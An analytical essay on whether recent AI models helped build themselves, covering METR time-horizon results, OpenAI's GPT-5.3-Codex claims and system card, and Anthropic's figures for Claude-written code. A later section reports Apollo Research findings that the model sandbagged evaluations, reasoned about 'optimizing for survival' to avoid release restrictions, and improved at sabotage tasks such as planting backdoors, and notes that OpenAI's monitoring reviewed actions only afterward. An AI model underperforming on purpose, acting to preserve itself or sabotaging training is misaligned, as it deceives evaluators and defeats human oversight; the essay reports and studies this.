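The public tasks made the biggest difference to Opus 4.6's time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are available online, and excluding them barely changes the time horizons of most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had solved these four between 0% and 50% of the time, whereas Opus 4.6 solved three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public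 tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

Because these four tasks are close to the work of building AI, Opus 4.6 may have improved most at the skills that recursive self-improvement needs. But four tasks are very few, and all of them involve optimizing something a computer can score. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is between a third and two-thirds longer than Opus 4.5's, depending on how much the March correction lowered the older figure. That is roughly the increase expected over 73 days on METR's trend, and it fits Transformer's first impression.

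METR also publishes 95% confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. The interval for Opus 4.5 was 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 falls just inside it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* pointed out that 95% is a demanding standard and that METR could publish much narrower intervals at about 70% confidence. Both models also faced the same tasks. Most of the uncertainty is about which tasks METR happened to include, and that affects both scores in similar ways, so Opus 4.6 was almost certainly better than Opus 4.5 at this kind of work, though whether it was ahead of trend depends on the analysis.

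Two weeks before the releases, a METR researcher warned in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that many people overstate how precise time horizon measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

### What users noticed

The reactions Mowshowitz collected are just as mixed, though some users saw a leap. David Spies thought Anthropic had undersold Opus 4.6 by not naming it Opus 5, after it found obscure bugs in a huge codebase just by reading the code. Ben Schulz called it "a step change" for theoretical physics. Dean Ball reported that both new models picked up useful facts from earlier projects on his computer, much as an engineer learns on the job. This made him more optimistic that AI could learn continually without a new breakthrough.

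Others were less impressed. Two users independently put the improvement from 4.5 to 4.6 at 0.1, the change in version number. Jan D, who used the model to write graph theory proofs, saw no progress. Malcolm Vosen found it noticeably better, but not "the quantum leap" that 4.5 had been. Alon Torres could give it a wider range of work but spent about as much time as before checking the results. Many people also thought its writing had become worse.

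These are first impressions from people who follow an AI blogger, not a survey, but they help explain why the benchmarks disagree. Dan Schwarz found that Opus 4.6 matched Opus 4.5 on a test of online research at about half the cost and in half the time. Such a change could greatly help users who give a model long, hard jobs, though those who ask for short pieces of code might not notice a difference.

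Mowshowitz called the new models substantial upgrades, but he did not think Opus 4.6 allowed "another step change quite yet". His case for a turning point depended more on the pace of releases and AI's growing role in them than on how good Opus 4.6 was.

### Whether AI's help explains the advance

Even a clear jump in ability would not show that AI's work on the models had caused it, because Anthropic had also changed how it trained Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz noticed that the company had inadvertently disclosed in its sabotage risk report that it had scaled up reinforcement learning by a large factor. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the answer.

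If this explains most of the advance, the gains should be largest on tasks with checkable answers and patchy elsewhere. To a fair extent they were. Opus 4.6 improved greatly on METR's four optimization tasks, while users complained about its prose. One user, Charles, asked it for feedback on a running session and got "complete gibberish" that could have come from a much older model. He took this as a sign of how much reinforcement learning was adding in areas such as coding. The flat score on SWE-bench Verified fits less well, since a computer checks those answers too.

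Willison also linked the earlier jump in November to a year of reinforcement learning. The day after the releases, readsfast's *2026-02-06* (2026) similarly argued that the models had improved because the existing approach was working slightly better than expected, without any revolutionary new method. On this view, AI's help would still face the same limits as before, such as a shortage of training data for very long programming projects.

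Scaled-up training and AI's help could both have contributed. Claude may have written some of the software that made the larger training runs possible, in which case AI would deserve part of the credit for those runs too. But someone would have to show how much AI sped up the work, and Cowen and Mowshowitz did not try to do so. OpenAI, in a passage Ball quoted, attributed the recent Codex improvements to research projects "spanning months or years", which Codex was now speeding up. Much of that research must have started when the available models were far weaker.

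In a comment on Ball's second essay, a member of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects an intelligence explosion, estimated that current AI was speeding up research and development by less than 50% overall, because it could do some parts of the work but "not even close" to all of it. If all the work on Opus 4.6 took place in the 73 days after Opus 4.5 came out, a 50% speedup would mean the same work would have taken about 110 days without AI. AI would therefore have brought the release forward by about five weeks at most. That lead would be valuable to a company in a close race, but it would be far short of an intelligence explosion. The commenter expected the explosion around the time AI could do all of the research, which was probably still years away but could conceivably happen in 2026.

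Ball pointed out that the leading companies were about to open data centers far larger than any before, just as they began to automate research in earnest. If progress sped up later in 2026, the cause would be even harder to identify, because more compute and more AI labor would both be plausible explanations.

### Why that day?

Some people who saw a turning point dated it earlier. On January 4, a month before the two releases, Willison (2026) wrote that November 2025 felt like an inflection point, when a small improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and much harder programming problems become possible. He credited Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. By September, in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), he had replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, the model OpenAI released in November. He wrote that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were incremental upgrades, but that they took coding agents from often making mistakes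 to being reliable enough for daily use.

The software author Martin Fowler agreed with Willison in *November Inflection* (2026). Fowler had programmed for almost forty years, and sometime in late 2025 he wrote his last lines of code by hand without realizing it.

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), published on November 24, Willison looked back over the year and counted these:

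- **November 2025:** Coding agents became reliable.
- **June and July 2026:** With Claude Fable 5, he could set a goal, supply the right tools and let the model solve the problem by brute force.
- **September and October 2026:** Models became good at 3D modeling and at making games that were fun to play.

He was still deciding whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, deserved to be a fourth. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex do not appear in the post.

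Willison was judging what models could do for him as a programmer, not how much AI contributes to building AI. A very important change could happen inside the companies before he noticed anything. But the companies' engineers use the same coding agents he does. If those agents became reliable in November, Anthropic's staff had reliable agents for the whole period between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, too, called Opus 4.5 "the threshold moment for Claude Code". By the argument's own logic, the important date is when AI became good enough to help, which came before the model it helped to build.

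A release date is also a poor guide to when a model starts contributing. Customers got both models on February 5, but Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 internally for some time, and OpenAI was using early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex while still training the final one.

Some processes have a turning point that can be dated to the day. In the Chicago reactor, *k* passed 1, and the physicists could watch the reaction begin to sustain itself. Nobody has an instrument that can detect such a moment in AI research. A lasting change in the speed of progress would show up only after several more releases, and researchers would then have to estimate its date by fitting a line to the data. A change in who does the work could be easier to date, for example if a company let an AI system choose research goals for the first time, but outsiders would know the day only if the company told them.

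The companies' public statements do have an exact date. On February 5, OpenAI for the first time described one of its models as instrumental in creating itself. Within a week, Shumer's essay had brought that statement to a large audience that had never heard of recursive self-improvement.

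## OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself

In the opening of its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", the statement that Shumer's essay spread. OpenAI explained in the next sentence that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. The Decoder shortened the claim to "helped build itself" in its headline.

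"Instrumental" could mean anything from indispensable to useful. The examples OpenAI gave further down of what Codex had done are a better guide than the slogan.

### The tasks OpenAI listed

The table sorts the tasks by whether they could change the model's weights, its harness, or its operation (how OpenAI runs it for users).

| Task | What it could change | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Weights, through the researchers | Research team |
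| Tracking patterns during training and analyzing the quality of interactions | Weights, if researchers acted on the findings | Research team |
| Proposing fixes | Weights, if researchers adopted them | Research team |
| Building apps to compare the model's behavior with that of earlier models | Nothing directly | Research team |
| Optimizing the harness and adapting it to the new model | Harness | Engineering team |
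| Finding bugs in how the harness presents text to the model | Harness | Engineering team |
| Finding the cause of low cache hit rates | Operation, perhaps also the harness | Engineering team |
| Scaling GPU clusters during the launch | Operation | Engineering team |
| Classifying session logs from early testing | Nothing directly | One researcher |
| Building data pipelines for the test results | Nothing directly | One data scientist |

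The work on the training run matters most for recursive self-improvement, because it is the only work on the list that could have made the model more capable. OpenAI also gave the least detail about this work. It did not say what the bugs were, how many of Codex's proposed fixes the researchers used, or whether any of them improved the final model.

When some users ran into strange problems, engineers used Codex to trace them to bugs in how the harness assembled the text that the model reads. Codex also worked out why cache hit rates were low. A server can store its calculations for text it has already processed and reuse them when the next request starts with the same text. When the hit rate is low, the server repeats more of this work, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Fixing this improves the product's speed and cost but doesn't make the model more capable.

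During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex also added and removed GPUs, the chips that run AI models, as demand rose and fell. Ordinary software has long done this kind of scaling automatically, and the model had already finished training by then, although of everything on the list, this sounds the most like an AI working unsupervised.

In the session-log example, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex came up with several simple text-search patterns for estimating how often the model asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how far each task had progressed. It ran them over all the logs and reported that users were happier and that the model made more progress per turn with fewer questions. The model therefore chose the method for answering a person's question, and it was measuring its own success with fairly crude tools.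 OpenAI did not mention whether anyone had checked the classifications by hand.

Early testing had produced counterintuitive results, so the data scientist worked with GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines (software that collects and prepares data) and richer charts than OpenAI's standard dashboards allowed. Codex then summarized the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

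People set the goal in every case, and OpenAI did not describe Codex approving any change to the training run or deciding when to release the model. By the definitions used earlier, this is AI-assisted development, with Codex sometimes choosing how to do the job.

### What "itself" refers to

OpenAI said the team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to "improve training and support the deployment of later versions". Those early versions were already useful, but each differed from the model that customers got. No model can help with the training that produced it, because its final weights don't exist until that training ends.

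The name "Codex" is also ambiguous because the harness and the models share it. The announcement credits "Codex", not GPT-5.3-Codex, with monitoring and debugging the training run. The opening claim mentions early versions of the new model, but OpenAI may have done some of the work with GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had released in December. Mowshowitz read the claim as being about the product, writing that "Codex now builds Codex" the same way Claude Code builds Claude Code. That could be entirely true of the harness even if people still made nearly all the decisions about the model.

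OpenAI also credits the finished GPT-5.3-Codex with scaling the GPU clusters. This work helped OpenAI deliver the model but not create it.

In OpenAI's claim, "itself" covers early versions of the model, the Codex product and the final model. The work done by early versions is the best case for a self-improvement loop, because an AI system did help produce a better one. But the announcement contains no evidence that the gains compound.

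### No estimate of the time saved

Altman said it was amazing to watch "how much faster we were able to ship" the model by using it, and called this "a sign of things to come". OpenAI wrote that its team was "blown away" by the acceleration, and that many researchers and engineers there said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier.

Neither Altman nor the announcement gave a figure for how much time Codex saved. The only duration in the list is the three minutes for summarizing the test data, and OpenAI did not say how long the data scientist would have needed alone. It also did not estimate when GPT-5.3-Codex would have come out if nobody had used Codex. Such an estimate would require a comparison, for example with similar bugs that researchers fixed without AI.

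Staff enthusiasm is a poor substitute for measuring how much time Codex saved. People can easily remember Codex finding a bug in minutes, but they have more trouble adding up the time they spent checking its work or following a wrong lead. OpenAI also chose its examples for an announcement meant to sell Codex, and all of them are successes. Codex very likely saved some time, but the announcement is equally compatible with a release that came two days early or a month early.

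OpenAI has since given at least one measured result. According to Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow*, in April GPT-5.5 analyzed weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for spreading work across GPUs, which raised token generation speed by more than 20%. This is a much better claim because OpenAI could compare the speed before and after. Like February's 25% speedup, though, it is about how fast the model produces answers rather than how fast OpenAI does research.

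In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to use other models "in a significant role" in supervising its training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Codex had helped monitor a training run in February, so OpenAI apparently did not consider that help a significant role in supervision.

### What the system card concluded

In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published the same day as the announcement, OpenAI concluded that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement".

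High is a capability threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety policy, which tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it could bring useful capabilities sooner but also make AI harder to control. For self-improvement, High means a model equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer".

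OpenAI said, based on two tests, that it could rule out the High level for self-improvement. This was a firmer claim than it made for cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out.

Monorepo-Bench tests whether a model can make the kind of code changes that OpenAI's engineers make. A monorepo is a single large store of code shared by many projects. The model gets a human-written description of what a real change should do, and the code as it stood before that change. It then edits the files using a command line and Python. It succeeds only if the new code passes every test in a set the model has not seen.

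GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI showed the scores in a chart. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the system card by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, gives GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 56%. This is a weak source, but its rounded score for the other test matches the one OpenAI later published.

The other test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, is much harder. It consists of 20 real problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of a large training run or a launch. A typical problem might be an unexplained drop in performance, a strange measurement during training or a subtle bug. The model gets the code and records from the original experiment and has to find and explain the cause.

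OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on this test than GPT-5.2-Codex. It later reported scores of 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, in the system card for GPT-5.5, and 8.33% for GPT-5.2-Codex, in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test has 20 problems, so the newer model solved about 1.2 on average and the older one about 1.7. A gap of half a problem is too small to show that the model had got worse, but there is also no sign of improvement on a test drawn directly from the difficulties of building OpenAI's models.

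### How much the two tests can tell us

OpenAI reported two tests of self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex, fewer than for earlier models. It had reported five for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, along with an outside evaluation by METR, and four for GPT-5.2-Codex in December, including an earlier test based on OpenAI's own pull requests.

One of the tests missing in February was PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published AI research from scratch, including writing the code and running the experiments. GPT-5.2-Codex had just set OpenAI's record on that test. Another was MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where GPT-5.2-Codex had done worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI brought MLE-bench back in March for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but did not report a score for GPT-5.3-Codex because of infrastructure problems. Without these scores, it is hard to say whether GPT-5.3-Codex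 had improved at running whole experiments, as opposed to changing code and diagnosing faults.

By September, OpenAI had replaced both of the February tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that models were starting to score too high for it to distinguish between them. A review also found that some OpenAI-Proof Q&A questions could not be solved under the test's conditions.

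The faulty questions make the 5.8% score look slightly less poor, though not by enough to change the conclusion. OpenAI did not say how many were faulty, but even if half were, GPT-5.3-Codex solved less than 12% of the rest. OpenAI's teams had eventually solved the original problems, although perhaps with information the model didn't have.

### How a model can speed up its makers and still fail

The announcement and the system card can both be right, because a tool can save engineers a lot of time without being able to replace one.

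An engineer might spend 30 hours a week on routine coding and 10 hours on one baffling bug. If Codex halved the time for the routine work but didn't help with the bug, the week's work would take 25 hours instead of 40, making the engineer 1.6 times as fast. Codex would still score zero on a test made up of such bugs. By Amdahl's law, the 10 hours spent on the bug would limit the speedup to fourfold, however fast the routine work became.

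OpenAI-Proof Q&A is close to such a test, since OpenAI included only problems that took a team more than a day. A model that could fix every one-hour bug in the company might fail all 20 problems. The test is also scored more strictly than daily work, where an engineer can guide Codex, reject its first answer or use a half-correct one.

The results for GPT-5.5 show how wide this gap can be for a single model. In April, OpenAI added a test of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on this test, but scored below GPT-5.3-Codex's 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI also roughly estimated how long each bug had taken a researcher to fix, and counted any help that would unblock the researcher, such as a partial explanation. Even by that generous standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs that had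 taken longer to fix.

It is harder to explain why GPT-5.3-Codex would be the *first* model instrumental in creating itself, when it did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on either test. One possibility is that the tests didn't measure what had improved. Monitoring a training run involves operating a computer through many steps, and the new model gained 13 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests something similar. Another possibility is that OpenAI's staff had simply started to delegate more of their work. OpenAI may also have chosen the word "first" partly for marketing.

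### Mowshowitz's reading of the results

Mowshowitz was not reassured that the model was below High, because he considers High a very late warning. If AI could fully stand in for a mid-career research engineer, he wrote, "you are damn close to being fully off to the races", and it would soon reach Critical, the next threshold. On this view, AI could speed up research a good deal while remaining below the level of self-improvement that calls for extra safeguards under OpenAI's safety policy.

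He also found the flat scores suspicious. He thought GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly and substantially better than GPT-5.2-Codex, so he asked whether it might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. He wanted OpenAI to look closely at the questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong, especially in OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned explicitly about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

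Apollo also found that the model had become much better at sabotage. Apollo told it to damage another AI model by training it further, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts in machine learning. These results show that the model had improved at some kinds of machine-learning engineering, which makes its flat scores elsewhere more puzzling. But the tasks were short and the instructions explicit, so the results don't show that it could sabotage real research without anyone noticing.

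Still, sandbagging probably doesn't explain the drop on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The drop amounts to half a question, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.5, the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests of this kind, scored even lower on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. That comparison isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.5 often seemed to suspect that Apollo was testing it. But a test that is too hard, with some impossible questions, would produce low scores for all these models even if none of them held back.

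Mowshowitz's other objection was about autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently over long periods, and that it relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench. Once OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity, its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the rule only for models also capable of long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of this. Mowshowitz thought the wording was clear. He added that if OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, it should have assumed that the model had it, as it had done with cybersecurity.

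He also thought OpenAI had not properly considered the risks of letting a model help create itself. OpenAI did have some oversight of this work. For five months it had run a monitoring system, which by then covered all internal use of Codex through its standard harnesses. The monitoring gave OpenAI some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But it reviewed Codex's actions only afterward, so it could not have stopped a harmful change to a training run as it happened.

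## How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, and who says so

OpenAI listed jobs that Codex had done but did not say what share of the work they made up. People at Anthropic, by contrast, had for months been giving percentages for the code Claude writes, usually without explaining which code they were counting.

The announcement of Opus 4.6 does not give the percentage of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. Anthropic wrote "We build Claude with Claude", explaining that its engineers write code with Claude Code every day and try each new model on their own work first. This describes Claude as a tool that engineers use. The percentages came from interviews, posts on X and a spokesperson, and Cowen's column used one of the highest.

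### From a forecast to "effectively 100%"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, and he added that a programmer would still have to specify the overall app and the main design decisions. In September, at the end of the six months, he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic.

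In October, Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic in an interview with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at the Dreamforce conference. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". Coverage often dropped that qualification. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* uses "most teams" in its text and has no qualification in its headline.

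That autumn, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of merged code, which is code that staff have added to a shared codebase. It thought that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If the total also included scripts that someone ran once and threw away, Claude's share would probably be closer to 90% than to 50%.

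Redwood Research concluded that Amodei's offhand figures deserve little trust unless Anthropic backs them with something more precise, because he had an incentive to make his forecast look right. It expected the AI-written share of merged code to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026.

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in one day and 27 the day before. He put the figure for the rest of Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports lower figures from a company spokesperson, who put it at between 70% and 90% across the company and about 90% for Claude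 Code itself.

On February 3, two days before the releases, Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic's Labs team, spoke at the Cisco AI Summit. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes him as saying "Claude is now writing Claude", and then that for "most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing".

Five days later Cowen wrote that unnamed "Anthropic insiders" were claiming that Claude writes "effectively 100 percent of the code behind their products". Krieger was probably one of them, since the wording is so close to his, but Cowen's version left out the "most" in Krieger's "most products". Cowen also used the figure as evidence about the programming behind the new models. Krieger had been talking about products, which usually means things like Claude Code and the Claude app, and he may not have been counting the software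 that trains the models.

TIME reported in March, in a passage that Transformer quoted, that Claude was writing "some 70% to 90%" of the code used to develop Anthropic's future models. The spokesperson had given the same range in January for the whole company. TIME may have had a separate figure for model development, or may have described the company-wide estimate more narrowly.

The first properly defined figure came in June, in the essay *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, included scripts and experimental code.

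The 80% figure is cautious, because Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's code and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no person wrote. Even so, Amodei had predicted 90% within six months, and fourteen months after his forecast Anthropic could document only "more than 80%".

### Percentages of different totals

Most of these figures can be true together because they are shares of different things.

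| Who gave the figure, and when | Claude's share | Share of what | Why it may differ from the share of all merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2025 | 90% | Code on "many teams" | Leaves out teams that used Claude less |
| Redwood Research, autumn 2025 | About 50% | All merged code | Outside estimate |
| Cherny, January 2026 | 100% | His own code | One engineer, who runs the Claude Code team |
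| Spokesperson, January 2026 | About 90% | The code of Claude Code | One product, made by people who use it constantly |
| Spokesperson, January 2026 | 70–90% | Code across the company | May include code that nobody merged |
| Krieger, February 2026 | "Effectively 100%" | Code for most products | Leaves out some products, and perhaps research code |
| TIME, March 2026 | 70–90% | Code used in developing future models | Leaves out products, and may include experiments |
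| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | All merged code | – |

Different estimates of Claude's share can all be accurate if they cover different code. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Anthropic's staff merge 1,000 lines of code, of which 400 are for products, 400 for model development and 200 for internal systems. If Claude writes 98% of the product code, 75% of the model code and 60% of the internal code, it has written 392 + 300 + 120 = 812 lines, or 81%. Someone on a product team could then truthfully report "effectively 100%", someone in research 75%, and the company a little over 80%.

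Cherny's "pretty much 100%" for the whole company contradicts the spokesperson's 70% to 90%, which Fortune printed in the same article. Krieger's claim is also hard to reconcile with the 90% the spokesperson gave for Claude Code a few days earlier, since one would expect the share to be highest for that product. By June, according to Fortune (2026), Cherny was saying that Claude Code fully writes itself.

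If Redwood Research's estimate was about right, Claude's share of merged code rose from half to more than four-fifths in roughly seven months, and February 5 fell in the middle of that period. None of the figures measures Claude's share of the code behind Opus 4.6. Much of that code must have been older than the model, and people wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code until early 2025.

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for his own company in April 2026.

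### What 132 employees reported

The percentage of code Claude writes is a poor measure of how an engineer's day has changed. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) examined that change directly. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and interviewed 53 of them at length. It published the results that December.

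On average, the employees used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures a year earlier were 28% and 20%. About one in seven reported a productivity gain of more than 100%. According to the company's own records, the number of pull requests each engineer merged per day rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code.

But more than half of the employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work to Claude. They handed over tasks that were easy to check, boring or low-stakes, and kept high-level design and anything that needed taste or knowledge of the organization. One security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might propose, with a problem that only someone with experience would see.

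Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it had done. Most of the reported gain came from people doing more work, and the hours they spent on each kind of task fell only slightly.

Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human interventions fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session. These figures are counts, unlike the productivity estimates, and they show that staff were handing over longer stretches of work.

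The survey has weaknesses, and Anthropic listed most of them. About half of the respondents had answered posts on the company's internal chat, where people with strong feelings about Claude were more likely to reply. Of the 207 people the researchers contacted directly, 31% responded. Answers were not anonymous, since the first item on the form, which Anthropic published as *Claude at Work Survey*, is the employee's name. Respondents also had to remember how much they had used AI a year earlier and choose from bands 20 percentage points wide, so the 28% is approximate.

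The productivity estimates are probably the least reliable numbers. METR had found that experienced programmers working with AI on code they knew well overestimated how much the AI helped them. Anthropic answered that its employees tend not to give Claude the kinds of tasks that caused problems in METR's study. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that the employees' estimates are right.

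Amodei gave his "70, 80, 90%" figure the month after this survey. Even if he was right, the employees thought they were getting about one and a half times as much done, far less than the tenfold gain someone might infer from Claude writing 90% of the code.

### Who specifies and reviews the code

When Cherny submits 27 pull requests in a day, Claude has written every line, but Cherny has asked for the changes. A count of lines doesn't measure that contribution. The count would be the same whether Cherny had described each function in detail or typed a single vague sentence.

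Such a count can leave out a lot, as Cowork shows. Anthropic's staff have presented Cowork, an agent that manages files for people who don't program, as something Claude built. But in the account Nolan reports, Cherny said that his team built it in about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code. The idea came from watching users, who had noticed that Claude Code was good for much more than code. The result was essentially a friendlier version of an existing product. A week and a half is still remarkably fast, and Cowork is a good example of AI-assisted development.

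It is harder to see from outside how the code is reviewed. Amodei argued at Dreamforce that a company whose AI writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers, because they move to reviewing, supervising and solving the hardest problems. But human review had become a bottleneck, and the response Cherny described in June was to use more AI. He said in Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026) that several Claude agents with different "personas" now review code together, and that "we catch pretty much every bug".

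When Anthropic went back over the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, it found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them. That is useful, because those bugs had already got past skilled engineers. It is also far fewer than nearly every bug, though Cherny may have been describing a newer and better system. As Claude takes over more of the reviewing, the share of code it writes also becomes a poorer guide to how much of their company's code people understand.

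### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported in the essay that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Other versions of this figure use different baselines. The essay's introduction uses 2021–2025, Fortune (2026), in its first report on the essay, used "before 2025", and *RSI Is the New AGI* uses the first quarter of 2023. These differences hardly matter, because output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 through 2024. But three days later Fortune reported a company-wide eightfold increase "since the beginning of the year". That would be a far bigger claim, since output had been climbing throughout 2025, and a company's total also grows when it hires people. The comparison with 2024 is the one to use, because Anthropic published it alongside its data.

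The two headline numbers are consistent with people writing as much code as they did in 2024. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 was one unit, almost all of it typed by people, then by mid-2026 it was eight units, of which Claude wrote at least 80%, or 6.4 units. This leaves up to 1.6 units that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude, which is more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. People were probably typing much less than before, because some of the remainder is automatically generated and Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work. Even so, Claude's share could have reached 80% mostly because Claude added a great deal of new code, and only partly because it replaced what people used to write.

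The value of that extra code depends on whether anyone needed it. In the 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This included nice-to-have dashboards, documentation, tests and small repairs that nobody had found time for. They used Claude in 59% of their work, which implies that about 16% of all their work would not have happened without it.

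Some of Claude's code was valuable. Anthropic wrote that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Customers no doubt benefited, but Anthropic did not save four years of work, because it would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on the fixes.

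The extra code matters for recursive self-improvement only where it helps build a better model. In one example from the survey, the pre-training team, which handles the first and largest stage of training Claude, used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work consisted of running additional experiments. Those experiments could well lead to better models. But a line count gives their code the same weight as code for an unused chart, even though a one-line correction to a training run may be more useful than either.

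Anthropic concedes part of this, calling lines of code an imperfect measure and its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. It also wrote that it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they produce. The previous autumn, Redwood Research had pointed out that employees of a company that sells a coding agent have other good reasons to use it as much as they can, such as learning what it can do and testing the product. That use raises AI's share of the code whether or not it saves time.

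The quality of the code also matters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained in January that models make "subtle conceptual errors", overcomplicate code and leave unused code behind, all of which can add to the line count. Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. Opus 4.6 came out between those dates, so the code Claude contributed to it was probably somewhat worse on average than what Anthropic's engineers would have written.

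A January 2026 study in *Science* provides a comparison from outside the AI companies. According to Futurum Group's *100% AI-Generated Code*, the researchers analyzed more than 30 million changes to Python code by 160,000 programmers on GitHub. They found that AI had written 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that productivity had risen by only 3.6%, and only among experienced programmers. The data must predate the best coding agents, so the study is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. But it is clear evidence that AI can write a large share of code while output rises only slightly.

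The essay also doesn't establish whether Claude's code made Claude much better. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic doesn't break down how much of its models' recent gains came from AI's help and how much came from more computing power, more data and research led by people.

### Why faster coding speeds up research less than it seems

Suppose all the code were necessary and as good as a person's. Research would still speed up by much less than coding does. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect:

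speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time that goes to the part AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes.

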